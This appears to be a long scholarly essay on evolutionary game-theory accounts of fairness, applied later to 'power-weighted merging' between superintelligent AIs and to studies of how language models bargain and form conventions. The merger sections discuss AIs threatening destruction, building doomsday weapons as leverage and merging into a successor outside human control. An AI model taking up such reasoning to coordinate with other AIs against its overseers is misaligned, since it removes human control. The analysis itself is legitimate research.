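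The conclusion is only that the belief is unsupported, and an unsupported belief can be true. The conclusion also does not help the other side of a dispute. The best hunter in the band could not use it to show that he deserves whatever he catches, because natural selection also explains why people favour their own interests.

Richard Joyce and Sharon Street extend the argument from particular beliefs to morality as a whole. According to Kahane, Joyce points out that the evolution of the moral sense can be explained without assuming that anything really was right or wrong. Joyce concludes that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs, but suggests they might keep moral language as a useful fiction.

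Street argues against objectivists, who hold that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. If objectivists say that natural selection led people towards these values, they make an implausible scientific claim. If they say it did not, selection has pushed people's judgements in directions unrelated to the truth, and most of those judgements are probably mistaken. Street finds it hard to believe that most of them are mistaken, so she rejects objectivism.

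### Replies to the debunking argument

One reply is that the first premise is too broad. Kahane doubts that all moral beliefs have a straightforward evolutionary explanation, since they vary so much between and within cultures. If evolution has influenced some beliefs more than others, people should lose confidence in each belief in proportion to evolution's influence on it.

The objection from cultural variation works better against Joyce and Street than against a debunker of fairness norms. Kahane thinks evolutionary debunkers are committed to innate dispositions, which makes cultural variation a problem for them. But the bargaining models allow strategies to spread by imitation, so they can explain variation without innate dispositions. The models show only how a norm could have arisen, but the debunker may not need the exact history. As Kahane says, it may be enough to show that the belief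 is much more likely to have come from some process unconnected with moral truth than from one connected with it.

Another reply is that the argument is hard to limit to its intended targets. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, hoping to strengthen the case for utilitarianism, use it against the intuition that pushing one person in front of a trolley to save five is worse than diverting the trolley so that it kills one. Kahane answers that utilitarians extend an evolved concern for others to everyone, and that if the concern is suspect, so is its extension. He imagines a man who feels compelled to count the blades of grass in his backyard. Telling him that his backyard is nothing special would not give him a reason to count all the grass in the world. An egalitarian who wants to extend the hunters' custom to all humanity likewise needs to show that the custom was worth extending. If the argument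 also applied to the principles people use to weigh evidence, it would undermine itself.

The most important reply for the theories discussed here is that the second premise assumes objectivism, the view that there is an independent truth about fairness, which evolution could have missed. People who think that values come from human concerns deny that there is such a truth. If fairness is whatever people would agree to under certain conditions, a norm they would agree to under those conditions is fair however it arose. Kahane accepts that the argument has no force against people who reject objectivism, and notes the odd result that someone might have to change their views about right and wrong after changing their mind about the nature of value.

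Theories based on agreement still face some difficulties of this kind. Suppose that fair terms are those people would accept if nobody could threaten anybody else. If a society reached its 7–3 split because one group could threaten the other, that history is a reason to doubt that the split is fair, and the debunker can point this out without appealing to any independent moral truth. If fair terms are instead those people would accept given their actual powers, the same history does not count against the split. Explaining how people came to agree does not settle which kind of agreement matters.

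### What the models explain about morality

Debunking and vindicating explanations of a moral belief both depend on the models explaining the belief. D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, complains that evolutionary accounts tend to contain little about what morality is. He thinks one plausible conception of morality is based on sanctions, and argues that Skyrms's model of justice does not meet this conception's constraints on an explanation.

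On this kind of view, thinking that an action is wrong is roughly thinking that it deserves guilt or blame. In the three-demand game, a greedy player, who demands 2/3, gets nothing in a population of fair players, and this loss is enough to eliminate the strategy. Nobody needs to feel guilty about demanding 2/3 or blame others for it, so the model could explain why people demand half without explaining why they think they ought to.

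A model that explains only behaviour gives the debunker no account of where the belief in fairness came from. The optimist can use such a model to defend the habit of dividing equally, but not to show that people who demand more deserve blame. Sugden's account of how people come to resent drivers who break an expected rule might fill the gap, but it adds psychology that the models lack.

D'Arms allows that game theorists can answer by defending a different conception of morality. Volkov does so with epistemic emotionism, which ties moral concepts to emotions, and offers a computational model to show that the approach can work. Such a model could show how guilt or anger might come to support a norm, which would make the debunker's first premise easier to defend. It would not establish that human moral emotions actually evolved that way.

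### The vindicating argument

An optimist can argue that people have good reason to keep a norm if it solves a real problem, everyone gains from having it, and people would still have reason to follow it if they knew its origin.

Driving on the left easily meets all three conditions. It prevents collisions, it benefits everyone on the road, and drivers would not switch sides if they learned that the choice was a historical accident. The hunters' custom also meets them, as long as the hunters' luck is similar enough. The optimist's argument concerns the reasons these particular people have, so it does not require equal shares to be right in every possible society.

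The stable but oppressive convention in which greens take 7 out of 10 and yellows take 3 passes all three tests. It divides the resource without conflict, and yellows prefer 3 to the nothing they would get if bargaining failed. A yellow who knew the convention's whole history, including the accidents that began it, would still do best by demanding 3 as long as greens demand 7. Yet the convention gives yellows less than half as much as greens because of the group they belong to.

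The main problem is the claim that everyone gains, which does not specify a baseline for comparison. The table shows each side's gain from a 7–3 split relative to three alternatives. In the second alternative, everyone demands 3, 5 or 7 at random and receives about 2.89 on average.

| Alternative to the 7–3 split | Green's gain | Yellow's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining always fails | 7 | 3 |
| Everyone demands 3, 5 or 7 at random | 4.11 | 0.11 |
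| Everyone demands 5 | 2 | −2 |

Yellows gain almost nothing from the convention compared with random demands, and they do worse than they would under equal division. The argument therefore gives both groups a reason to prefer the convention to constant conflict, but it gives yellows no reason to prefer it to equal division. The same argument would equally support equal division over conflict.

An optimist could make the last condition stricter by requiring that people who know a norm's origin still endorse it, not merely follow it. Many yellows would probably not endorse the 7–3 split. But Qizilbash's worry about people who adapt to deprivation applies here too. Yellows who have learned to expect little might understand the history and still think their share fair.

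Another possibility is to ask which convention people would choose if they did not know whether they would be green or yellow. With an equal chance of each, a person expects 5 units under either convention, so the choice depends on further assumptions. Equal division is better if each extra unit matters less to a person than the last, or under Binmore's rule that people may ask for a new draw. These assumptions about how to judge a convention do not follow from the fact that it evolved.

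### Stable conventions and just ones

A convention is stable if nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from it. Calling it just means that people ought to accept its terms, including those who do worst under it. O'Connor says that members of oppressed groups often face conditions like those of the yellows. Their compliance shows that the convention is stable but gives very little indication of whether it is just. O'Connor also separates theories of the contracts people actually reached from theories of what would justify a contract, and places the evolutionary models in the first group.

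Punishment makes the difference even clearer. It can keep a useful custom in place, but Skyrms observes that people have also stoned and burned those they considered traitors or heretics. The punishers no doubt believed they were making some sacrifice to serve their community. In a game, such punishment may stabilise a convention just as mild punishment stabilises meat sharing.

How long a convention has lasted does little to justify it either. Seabright (2006) reports Binmore's belief that only broadly egalitarian rules are defensible in modern industrial societies, but points out that societies between the foraging and industrial ages flourished for thousands of years with highly unequal ideas of justice. If survival were a sign of justice, those societies would be strong evidence for hierarchy.

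A just arrangement can also be unstable. Sharing honey equally may be the fairest rule available to a band and still collapse if foragers can secretly eat what they find. Stability therefore matters to a moral reformer because it limits which arrangements can last, but the reformer needs other grounds for choosing among them.

### Reform without moral authority

Skyrms separates explaining a norm from evaluating it. In his lecture, he says that an evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do". He describes existing social contracts as not altogether admirable and adds that people can try to change them. Evolutionary models may help by showing which alternatives are possible and what would have to change, such as who deals with whom.

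This position avoids treating evolution as a moral guide, but Skyrms offers no standard for deciding which parts of a social contract are admirable. His theory does not require one because it aims to explain how different contracts arise, whereas Rawls and Harsanyi have to say what people should choose behind a veil of ignorance. Skyrms's theory therefore does not establish whether yellows are entitled to equal shares.

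Binmore denies that anyone has a source of moral authority, yet he recommends reform. In a passage from 2009 that Ślepowroński quotes, he describes his own hopes for a better society as accidents of his personal history and culture. He thinks the same is true of everyone else's hopes, and that naturalists differ only in not inventing an authority to impose theirs. Still, he would like people to use the original position to guide large-scale reform, because he thinks their descendants would lead more satisfying lives in a fairer society.

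These views are consistent if Binmore's recommendations have the form "if you want this, do that". His lecture uses the Stag Hunt as an example. Adam and Eve each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A society in which nobody cooperates could double everyone's payoff by changing together. But Eve should expect to do better by cooperating only if she thinks Adam is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, and Adam would promise to cooperate whatever he intended, because he gains if she cooperates. Binmore concludes that urging people to trust one another is a waste of time, and that reformers should create situations in which trust makes sense.

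In the Stag Hunt, everyone wants the result of the reform, so Binmore does not need moral authority to recommend it. A change from 7–3 to equal division is different because greens lose the 2 units that yellows gain. Binmore can advise people who already want equality on how to get it, but he cannot give a green who does not want it a reason to accept it. In his 2009 passage, he accepts that a social contract changes when enough people with similar aspirations are close enough to power. This may accurately describe how reform happens, but it applies equally to reforms that make yellows worse off.

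Lahno (2006), in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, disputes Binmore's claim that only conditional advice makes sense. A categorical imperative tells people what to do whatever they want. Lahno argues that a naturalist can recognise the importance of such imperatives in moral practice, as Hume did in his theory of promising, and that if Binmore's own theory is correct, moral practice must include them. This is plausible because a person who treated every promise as a means to an end would reconsider it whenever breaking it looked profitable, and others would have less reason to rely on that person's word. But the usefulness of treating a norm as unconditional does not show that it binds people unconditionally.

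Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that Binmore's theory is vulnerable to moral scepticism. According to Ślepowroński, the worry is that people might no longer want to follow their ideas of fairness once they learn that past power relations shaped them. This bears on the optimist's requirement that a norm survive knowledge of its origin. Hédoin considers the answer that fairness is simply a convention, but thinks it reduces morality to behaviour and leaves nothing special about morality. He prefers versions of conventionalism that emphasise the reasons that establish a convention. Such reasons are a more promising way to distinguish the hunters from the greens and yellows. The hunters can explain why equal sharing is better for each of them than keeping their own catch, whereas the only reason a green can give a yellow for the 7–3 split is that greens already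 demand 7.

### The case for egalitarian policies

Ślepowroński argues that Binmore's theory can undermine the egalitarian policies Binmore wants it to support. For the sake of argument, he accepts Binmore's account of how fairness evolved, and asks whether it would justify using fairness norms on a larger scale.

Ślepowroński's first objection draws on Binmore's own warnings. Binmore calls it misleading to generalise from small, close-knit groups to whole societies, and he explains cooperation in one-off laboratory games as fairness applied outside the setting for which it evolved. Ślepowroński thinks national redistribution could be another such misapplication. Equal sharing may suit hunters whose food spoils within days, but a society that stores and invests may become poorer if it copies them. People would then have to choose between fairness and prosperity, and Binmore's theory provides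 no method for making that choice.

Binmore answers that the original position could help with large problems if people used it as they already do for small ones, but he does not say in detail what this would mean. Ślepowroński asks whether it might require higher taxes on the rich, or something closer to the compulsory sharing of foragers.

Ślepowroński also objects that Binmore does not compare fairness with alternatives such as markets, laws and hierarchies, which already coordinate large societies. A proper comparison would consider how well each works among many different people, what resources it takes to enforce and how it distributes the benefits. Ślepowroński expects the best arrangement to combine them, with fairness norms settling local disputes and other institutions settling larger ones. He calls the resulting attitude scepticism about fairness, and denies that it must lead to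 scepticism about morality in general.

This is a good objection to the inference from "fairness evolved" to "modern states should use it more", but it does not show that egalitarian policies would fail. A norm can work outside the setting in which it evolved, and only evidence about actual policies could show whether fairness does. Markets and hierarchies succeed in coordinating people, but that does not make their results just, since the 7–3 convention also coordinates greens and yellows perfectly.

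Ślepowroński recognises that local norms might entrench something like a caste system, so he wants basic rights and a freedom to leave. These safeguards depend on the judgement that a caste system is bad even when it coordinates people well. Like Binmore, he needs a moral reason for that judgement. An egalitarian who favours redistribution because an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one already has such a reason, and it would still hold if human ancestors had never shared food.

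## What the evolutionary accounts imply for power-weighted merging

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect future AI systems to settle their conflicts by merging. Two superintelligent agents, each far more capable than any human, would replace their separate objectives with a joint one. In power-weighted merging, the joint objective weights each agent's aims according to what that agent could secure without an agreement, so the stronger agent's aims count for more. Its advocates recommend it mainly as a way to avoid war. It can also sound fair, and theories of how fairness evolved may seem to explain why.

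### Value handshakes

Dai (2008) gave an early version of the idea in *trade or merge?*, starting with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with not knowing everything about each other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must keep checking that their staff serve the merged company. Two AIs could avoid these repeated checks by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and assets. They would need to check the new system only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

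The name "values handshake" appears in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story that Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who worked with Skyrms) reposted in 2017, about five years after writing it. In the story, a newly built AI reasons that an older and stronger one almost certainly exists and will destroy it. It simulates the older AI to negotiate a surrender, and threatens to ruin a region of space if the terms are bad. The simulated AI replies that it too woke up without knowing whether it was the oldest. Both therefore have reason to promise in advance to protect the weaker one's values, which they could do by both adopting the average of their two value systems.

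*Values handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes a later essay in which Alexander proposes different terms. In his example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They replace themselves with a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merger, unlike a treaty that gives each AI half the universe, lets them use every resource for whichever product it suits, and they can face any third party together. The essay appeared on April Fool's Day, though Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* treats it as serious.

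The AIs in the story agree to an average because neither knows which of them is stronger, much as Binmore's two hunters make an insurance pact before either knows who will be lucky. In the essay, both AIs know the odds, and the stronger one uses them to get better terms. A handshake can therefore lead to equal weights or to power weights, depending on what the agents know when they commit.

### A war over 100 units

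Suppose agents A and B contest 100 units of a resource. War would destroy 20 units and leave 80 to the winner, and both agents know that A would win with probability 0.7. Each agent's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets, so extra units matter less the more it has. The expected utility of war is 0.7 × √80, or about 6.26, for A and 0.3 × √80, or about 2.68, for B.

War gives A the same utility as a guaranteed 39.2 units, and gives B the same utility as a guaranteed 7.2. Both would therefore rather accept any division that gives A between about 39 and 93 units than fight. This range includes an equal split, even though A would probably win a war, because A would be exchanging a chance of 80 units for a guaranteed 50.

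If A receives x units, the joint objective is

w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x),

where w is the weight on A's utility. The merged agent maximises this by choosing x so that

w/(1 − w) = √x/√(100 − x).

Each division thus corresponds to one weight. The table compares five rules, with war as the disagreement point.

| Rule | A's units | B's units | A's gain in utility over war | B's gain in utility over war | Weight on A |
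|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 0.81 | 4.39 | 0.50 |
| Nash solution | 68.3 | 31.7 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| Units match the odds of winning | 70 | 30 | 2.11 | 2.79 | 0.60 |
| Equal gains in utility | 74.5 | 25.5 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0.63 |
| Weight matches the odds of winning | 84.5 | 15.5 | 2.93 | 1.26 | 0.70 |

An instruction to merge "in proportion to the chance of victory" could mean giving A 70 per cent of the units or giving A a weight of 0.7, and the two readings differ by 14.5 units. The Nash solution doesn't generally match either reading, although in this example it happens to give A close to 70 units.

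The equal-gains rule gives A more than open bargaining would, although it sounds egalitarian. At the equal-gains division, moving one unit from A to B would lower A's utility by about 0.06 and raise B's by about 0.10. Because their gains are equal at that point, the transfer would increase the product of the gains, so the Nash solution gives B more.

Like social indices, the weights depend on the scales used to measure utility. If all of B's utilities were doubled, the weight on A needed to produce the Nash division would rise from 0.59 to 0.75.

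With other utility functions, weights may not determine a division. Suppose that both of Alexander's AIs value their products in proportion to quantity, and that each unit of resource makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack. A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would make only paperclips, because a paperclip adds more to the joint objective than a thumbtack. With equal weights, it would be indifferent among all mixes. To get the 60–40 mix, the agents would have to specify it separately or let a lottery decide who gets the whole universe.

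In a comment on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, the reader aphyer points out that such agents also have less reason to compromise. A paperclip maximiser of this kind would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a certain half. In the war example, if the agents valued units in proportion to their number, the acceptable range for A would narrow from 39–93 units to 56–76. By compromising, they would gain only the 20 units that war destroys, because avoiding risk would have no value to them.

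### Threats and disagreements about the facts

A's share also depends on how much damage the agents can do. Another reader of the same story, Luke Perrin, expects an almost equal division if even the weaker AI can destroy nearly everything. In the example, if war destroyed 99 units instead of 20, the Nash solution would give A about 51.5 units, even though its chance of winning would still be 0.7. If war destroyed nothing, A would get about 71.6.

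B therefore gains almost 17 units if war becomes that destructive. A rule that bases weights on what each agent could secure without an agreement would reward B for its ability to cause ruin. It would also give both agents a reason to consider building such weapons before they negotiate. O'Connor distinguishes power to do things from power over others, but the rule counts both in the same way.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen considers cooperation between very unequal AIs implausible because of the imbalance of power and the difficulty of negotiating. But the imbalance alone does not remove the reason to agree. Even if A were certain to win the war, both agents would be better off with any division that gave A more than 80 units and B something. They might still fail to agree on a division, or to verify that the merged system would honour it.

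Disagreements about the facts further complicate the choice of weights. Harsanyi proved that an efficient agent acting for several principals with the same prior beliefs maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that if the principals' beliefs differ, the weights should shift over time towards whoever's beliefs fit the agent's observations better.

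Suppose A and B merge with the Nash weight of 0.59 on A. They disagree about whether a distant planet has water, which A thinks is 80 per cent likely and B thinks is 40 per cent likely. The answer doesn't affect the 100 units. Once they find out, each agent's weight is multiplied by the probability that agent gave to the actual answer, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If there is water, A's weight rises to 0.75 and its share to about 90 units. If there is none, A's weight falls to 0.33 and its share to about 19 units.

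In effect, the agents have made a bet that both expect to gain from. A estimates that its average utility rises from 8.27 to 8.45, and B estimates that its own rises from 5.63 to 6.68. Both would expect to do worse under Dai's proposal, which averages the agents' beliefs as well as their utilities and so would give A 68 units whatever they found. But A could lose the bet and end up with about half of the 39 units it would consider as good as war. It would then want to leave, so the merger has to be binding. The weights would also no longer match the balance of power they started from.

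### Whether balancing power makes a merger fair

Someone could defend power-weighted merging by appealing to Binmore's claim that fairness norms balance power. If he is right, and weights based on power also balance power, then such a merger would seem fair.

The claim about fairness norms is correct in one sense, but it does not determine which weights to use. Binmore means that a norm selects one of the many equilibria in which nobody has the power to do better by breaking away. In the war example, every division that gives A between 39 and 93 units balances power in this sense, because neither agent would rather fight. The claim rules out giving A 30 units, but it allows an equal split just as much as a weight of 0.7.

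The argument depends on the stronger claim that fairness norms give people more as their power increases. Binmore expects social indices to adjust until the fair outcome matches the Nash solution, which here would give A a weight of 0.59. However, he expects this only in a fixed context and after a period of social evolution, which two AIs meeting for the first time would not have had. Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects responded only partly to differences in disagreement payoffs, and many split the money equally. The evidence about human norms therefore does not favour any particular division between an equal split and the Nash solution.

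These norms also probably didn't evolve for problems like a merger. Binmore is describing small everyday problems that people face repeatedly, so what they consider fair can change with their circumstances. A merger would happen once and cover everything. If B were likely to become as strong as A within a century, a fairness norm that followed power would eventually give B half, whereas a merger based on today's odds would fix B's share at less than a third.

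Even if evolved norms supported power weights, it would not follow that anyone ought to accept those weights. Similarly, the stability of the 7–3 convention gives the yellows no moral reason to approve of it.

An advocate of power-weighted merging could drop the appeal to fairness and argue only that merging is better than war. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the economic idea of gains from trade to power struggles between agents with different values, and proposes ways to encourage compromise. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, could lead to a mostly great future. These are good reasons to want some agreement, but they apply to every division that both agents prefer to war, so they do not favour a weight of 0.7 over one of 0.5.

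### What a binding merger changes

Binmore's theory also suggests that a binding merger would call for a different fairness norm from the one people use in everyday life. He derives the proportional solution for agreements that nobody enforces and a utilitarian one for agreements that an outside power enforces. Binmore says an all-powerful, benign government would justify the utilitarian rule if it existed only to carry out what people had decided under fair conditions. He thinks the argument fails for real governments because officials have interests of their own.

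A merged AI could come closer to this ideal than any government if it had no aims beyond the joint objective. Such a merger supplies the enforcement under which the utilitarian rule applies, though this is an inference from Binmore's theory and not something he says about AI. A treaty might not supply that enforcement. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario about rival AIs, describes a treaty that a separate AI called Consensus-1 enforces with a robotic police force. If Consensus-1 had aims of its own, it would be in the same position as Binmore's officials, and the treaty would last only while enforcing it served those aims.

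Enforcement reverses the effect of the social indices because it replaces the proportional rule with the utilitarian one. A party with a higher index gets more under the proportional rule but less under the utilitarian rule, which divides each party's gain by that party's index before adding the results.

Suppose that existing norms gave A and B indices of 7 and 3, in line with their chances of winning. Without enforcement, A's gain would have to be 7/3 of B's, which happens when A gets 84.5 units. With enforcement, the merged agent would maximise

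√x/7 + √(100 − x)/3,

which puts a weight of only 0.3 on A. This would give A 15.5 units, but A would rather fight than accept less than 39.2, so 39.2 is what it would get. With the same indices, A would lose more than half of its share because the agreement had become binding.

Anyone who used the indices from everyday fairness norms as weights in a merger would therefore get Binmore's prediction backwards. The terminology makes this mistake easy. Ślepowroński multiplies payoffs by the indices instead of dividing by them, so in his convention a large index helps a player under the utilitarian rule and hurts that player under the proportional rule. Both conventions describe the same theory, but an index from one has the opposite effect in the other.

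The reversal disappears once the indices have settled, as in the Meeting Game. A's index is then about two thirds of B's, so A's weight is 0.59, and both rules select the Nash division.

The inference has a more serious limit. Binmore's utilitarian result requires both enforcement and a veil of ignorance. A merger provides the enforcement but not the veil, because A and B know which of them is stronger, and enforcement gives them no reason to act as if they didn't. If they are self-interested and can make binding agreements, one would expect them to reach the Nash solution.

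The AIs in Alexander's story come closer to Binmore's conditions because their ignorance is real. Before learning its role, an agent with an even chance of being A or B would expect a utility of 6.95 from the Nash solution and 7.07 from an equal split. It would choose the equal split, and the promise that bound it to the merger would also stop it from changing its mind if it turned out to be A. The agent would have to commit before it knew its own strength, so two AIs that already know their odds can't do this.

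### Explaining away the sense of fairness

Another argument is meant to debunk power-weighting. If power-weighting feels fair only because power shaped the norms people use to judge it, that feeling is no evidence that it is fair.

It isn't clear that power-weighting feels fair to most people. A 70–30 split might seem reasonable if A had produced 70 of the 100 units, but much less reasonable if A's better missiles gave it a 70 per cent chance of winning. People who approve of Alexander's 60–40 mix may think the stronger AI has earned its larger share. In that case, their intuition is about what the agents deserve, and an account of how power shapes norms might not explain it.

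The word "only" is also hard to support. Young's model and Binmore's account of the social indices describe how power could have shaped the norms, but actual norms may also reflect effort, need or the convenience of simple rules. If power was one of several causes, people should trust the feeling less than they did but need not dismiss it entirely.

The strongest version of the argument is that the process would have produced the same feeling whether or not the result was fair. In Young's model, a group with a disagreement payoff of 4 ends up with 7 units out of 10, whether that payoff comes from its own savings or from tribute it extracts by force. Most moral views treat these sources of advantage very differently, but the process depends only on the size of the payoff. A sense of fairness formed this way would be a poor guide when the source of an advantage matters morally, as it does in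 a merger under threat of war.

The debunking argument doesn't work against someone who thinks that fair terms are whatever the parties would accept given their actual powers. But that view has implications that are very hard to accept. It implies that B deserves 17 more units once war becomes destructive enough, and that B could come to deserve them by building a doomsday weapon.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not weaken the practical case for merging. Dai and Alexander base their cases on the costs of trade and war, which would be just as great if nobody had feelings about fairness. But an advocate who prefers a weight of 0.7 because it feels right would then need another reason for choosing it.

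### The same doubt about equal shares

Evolutionary models explain the intuition in favour of equal shares at least as well as they explain any intuition in favour of power-weighting. The processes in Skyrms's models and in the partner-choice model would have produced equal division whether or not it was right. So if the mere feeling that power-weighting is fair is no evidence for it, an egalitarian can't use the mere feeling that equal shares are fair to argue that the agents should merge with equal weights.

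An egalitarian could answer that the two norms have different histories, since equal division suited people in similar positions while power-weighting suited those who could threaten others. Equal division might have the more attractive history, but that history does not support using it for A and B, whose positions are unequal. Equal division might still be right for them, but not because it was useful to people in similar positions.

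Egalitarians need not rely on the intuition, because they can argue from total utility. In the war example, an equal split gives the largest total, 14.14, compared with 13.89 for the Nash solution and 13.13 for a weight of 0.7. This argument assumes that a unit of A's utility matters as much as a unit of B's. For people, one can defend that assumption by arguing that everyone's welfare matters equally. It is much less clear why the objectives of a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser should count equally, or at all.

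The case is different if the agents act for people. Suppose A represents seven billion people and B represents three billion, all with similar needs. Equal concern for each person would also give A 70 units, but because A represents 70% of the people rather than because of its odds of winning a war.

If the populations were reversed, equal concern would give A only 30 units. A would fight rather than accept less than about 39, so an egalitarian negotiating for B would have to choose between war and giving up about nine more units than equal concern allows. B's seven billion people would keep almost 61 units, far more than the 7.2 that B would find as good as fighting. The negotiator would have good reason to accept these terms, but could still call them unfair.

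## Whether AI agents would converge on similar norms

A and B can merge only if they expect the same division, whether or not either of them considers it fair. The evolutionary theories explain how human groups could have acquired such shared expectations through long practice at bargaining. AI agents might acquire them the same way, adopt them from people, or meet without having any.

### Daily traders and one-time rivals

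The evolutionary models rely on six conditions, though no single model needs all of them. People deal with one another repeatedly, take different roles at different times, observe how others behave, copy those who do well, belong to a large population of similar players, and compare gains by a common standard. The table shows whether each condition holds in two cases: millions of AI agents buying and selling every day on behalf of people and firms, and two superintelligent rivals making a single bargain that neither can undo.

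| Condition | Daily traders | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Yes, if agents keep lasting identities | No |
| Changing roles | Only for agents that both buy and sell | No, and each knows its own strength |
| Mutual monitoring | Easy, since software can keep full records | Useful only before they commit |
| Imitation | Yes, mostly through developers | Nobody to copy |
| Many similar players | Yes, often copies of the same few models | Only two, perhaps of different designs |
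| Shared standard of comparison | Money prices, for most purposes | None, unless they agree on one |

AI trading agents seem well placed to develop norms, but much depends on how people deploy them. Repeated trading helps only if agents can recognise those that have cheated them before, and a software agent could return under a new name. Because a shop's agent always sells and a shopper's agent always buys, a convention between them could come to favour sellers, just as conventions between visibly different groups can favour one group.

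Norms can also change much faster when many agents are copies of one model. Escaping the four-six trap required 1,334 people in a population of 10,000 to switch together. A developer whose model ran that many of the agents could switch them with one software update. Those agents would then earn slightly more than the rest, which would give other developers a reason to switch theirs too.

A developer could also use this power to end an equal convention. If more than a fifth of all agents demanded six, demanding four would become the best reply for the rest. A developer with 21 per cent of the agents would then average 4.74 units per meeting, less than the 5 it gave up, because its agents would still get nothing when they met one another. If they could recognise their own copies and share equally with them, the average would be 5.79.

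The rivals meet almost none of the conditions. A convention can't evolve within a one-time bargain, so any norm they share has to exist before they begin.

### Offers and demands by language models

Developers increasingly use large language models as agents that negotiate and make purchases. These models learn from human writing, which includes many discussions of fairness and many reports of the ultimatum game. A model may therefore offer half in that game because people usually do, even if no norm has arisen among AI agents.

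In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, where humans offer about 40 per cent on average, and demanded 32 to 41 per cent in the Nash demand game. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. When models bargained with each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent.

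Two players who each demand between 32 and 41 per cent leave 18 to 36 per cent of the resource unclaimed. A population of such players would be unstable in Skyrms's models, because a newcomer who demanded 59 per cent would get it from all of them. If these averages are typical, some process other than competition between strategies produced the demands, most likely training on human text followed by each developer's adjustments.

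The models differed much more in how often they cooperated in games such as the Prisoners' Dilemma, from 1.5 per cent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or generation. The comparison is flawed because Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But this can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even when its partner had just cooperated.

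Cooperation also changed between versions. It fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. Human norms change too, but usually without the people being replaced. Traders that learned what to expect from one version of a model might have to relearn it with the next.

Sixteen of the models played one another in every possible pair, so large models often met small ones. These players differed in ability but had equal bargaining power, because both players in a demand game have the same options and the same disagreement payoff. To find out whether AI norms depend on bargaining power, experimenters need to change what an agent gets without a deal.

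Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the ordinary ultimatum game, their average offers ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, and only one model came within five points of the human average. He then gave responders offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100, with refusal earning them nothing in one version and 40 points in the other.

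A responder that maximizes its own points should accept everything in the first version and refuse anything below 40 in the second. Only R1-Distill, the one model specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, set its threshold correctly in the second version, refusing offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games and accepting offers of 40 or more. Two models raised their threshold, but not far enough, two lowered it, and three had no threshold in either version. One of those three accepted every offer, even when it could have had 40 points by refusing 10.

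Another model, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 points when refusing would have earned it 40, but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold was close to the one usually reported for human responders, which suggests that it was repeating a known result instead of responding to the payoffs. The people in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments at least moved consistently in the right direction. Most of Bin Tareaf's models had no stable preference that could support a fairness norm, whether based on power or on equality. The results may not apply to larger models.

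### Conventions among language models

Researchers can separate imitation from interaction by using games in which human text does not supply the answer. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a population.

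Groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, settled on a single name from a list of ten letters. Three of the four models tested did so within about fifteen rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, a later study (2026), also reports that populations of language models reach consensus, but that the outcome depends on the model.

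When agents based on Llama 3.1 had to choose between two names, Q and M, they chose each about equally often in their first meeting, but their populations tended to settle on M because of an asymmetry in how the agents learned. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. With the names swapped, agents chose Q in only 45 per cent. A similar asymmetry in a bargaining game could lead a population to a particular division for reasons unrelated to fairness or power, and tests of single agents might not reveal it.

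Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other name. The share of the population needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. Human experiments suggest a threshold of about 25 per cent. An outsider could therefore change some AI conventions very easily.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models, when asked, answered that they were playing against one partner. Repeating whatever worked with that partner would not lead a population to a single name when different pairs first agree on different names. The success of the committed minorities also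 shows that the agents respond to the names they encounter. But Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the ultimatum game is a poorer test, because in informal trials in early 2024 most models said that they had based their choices on existing research.

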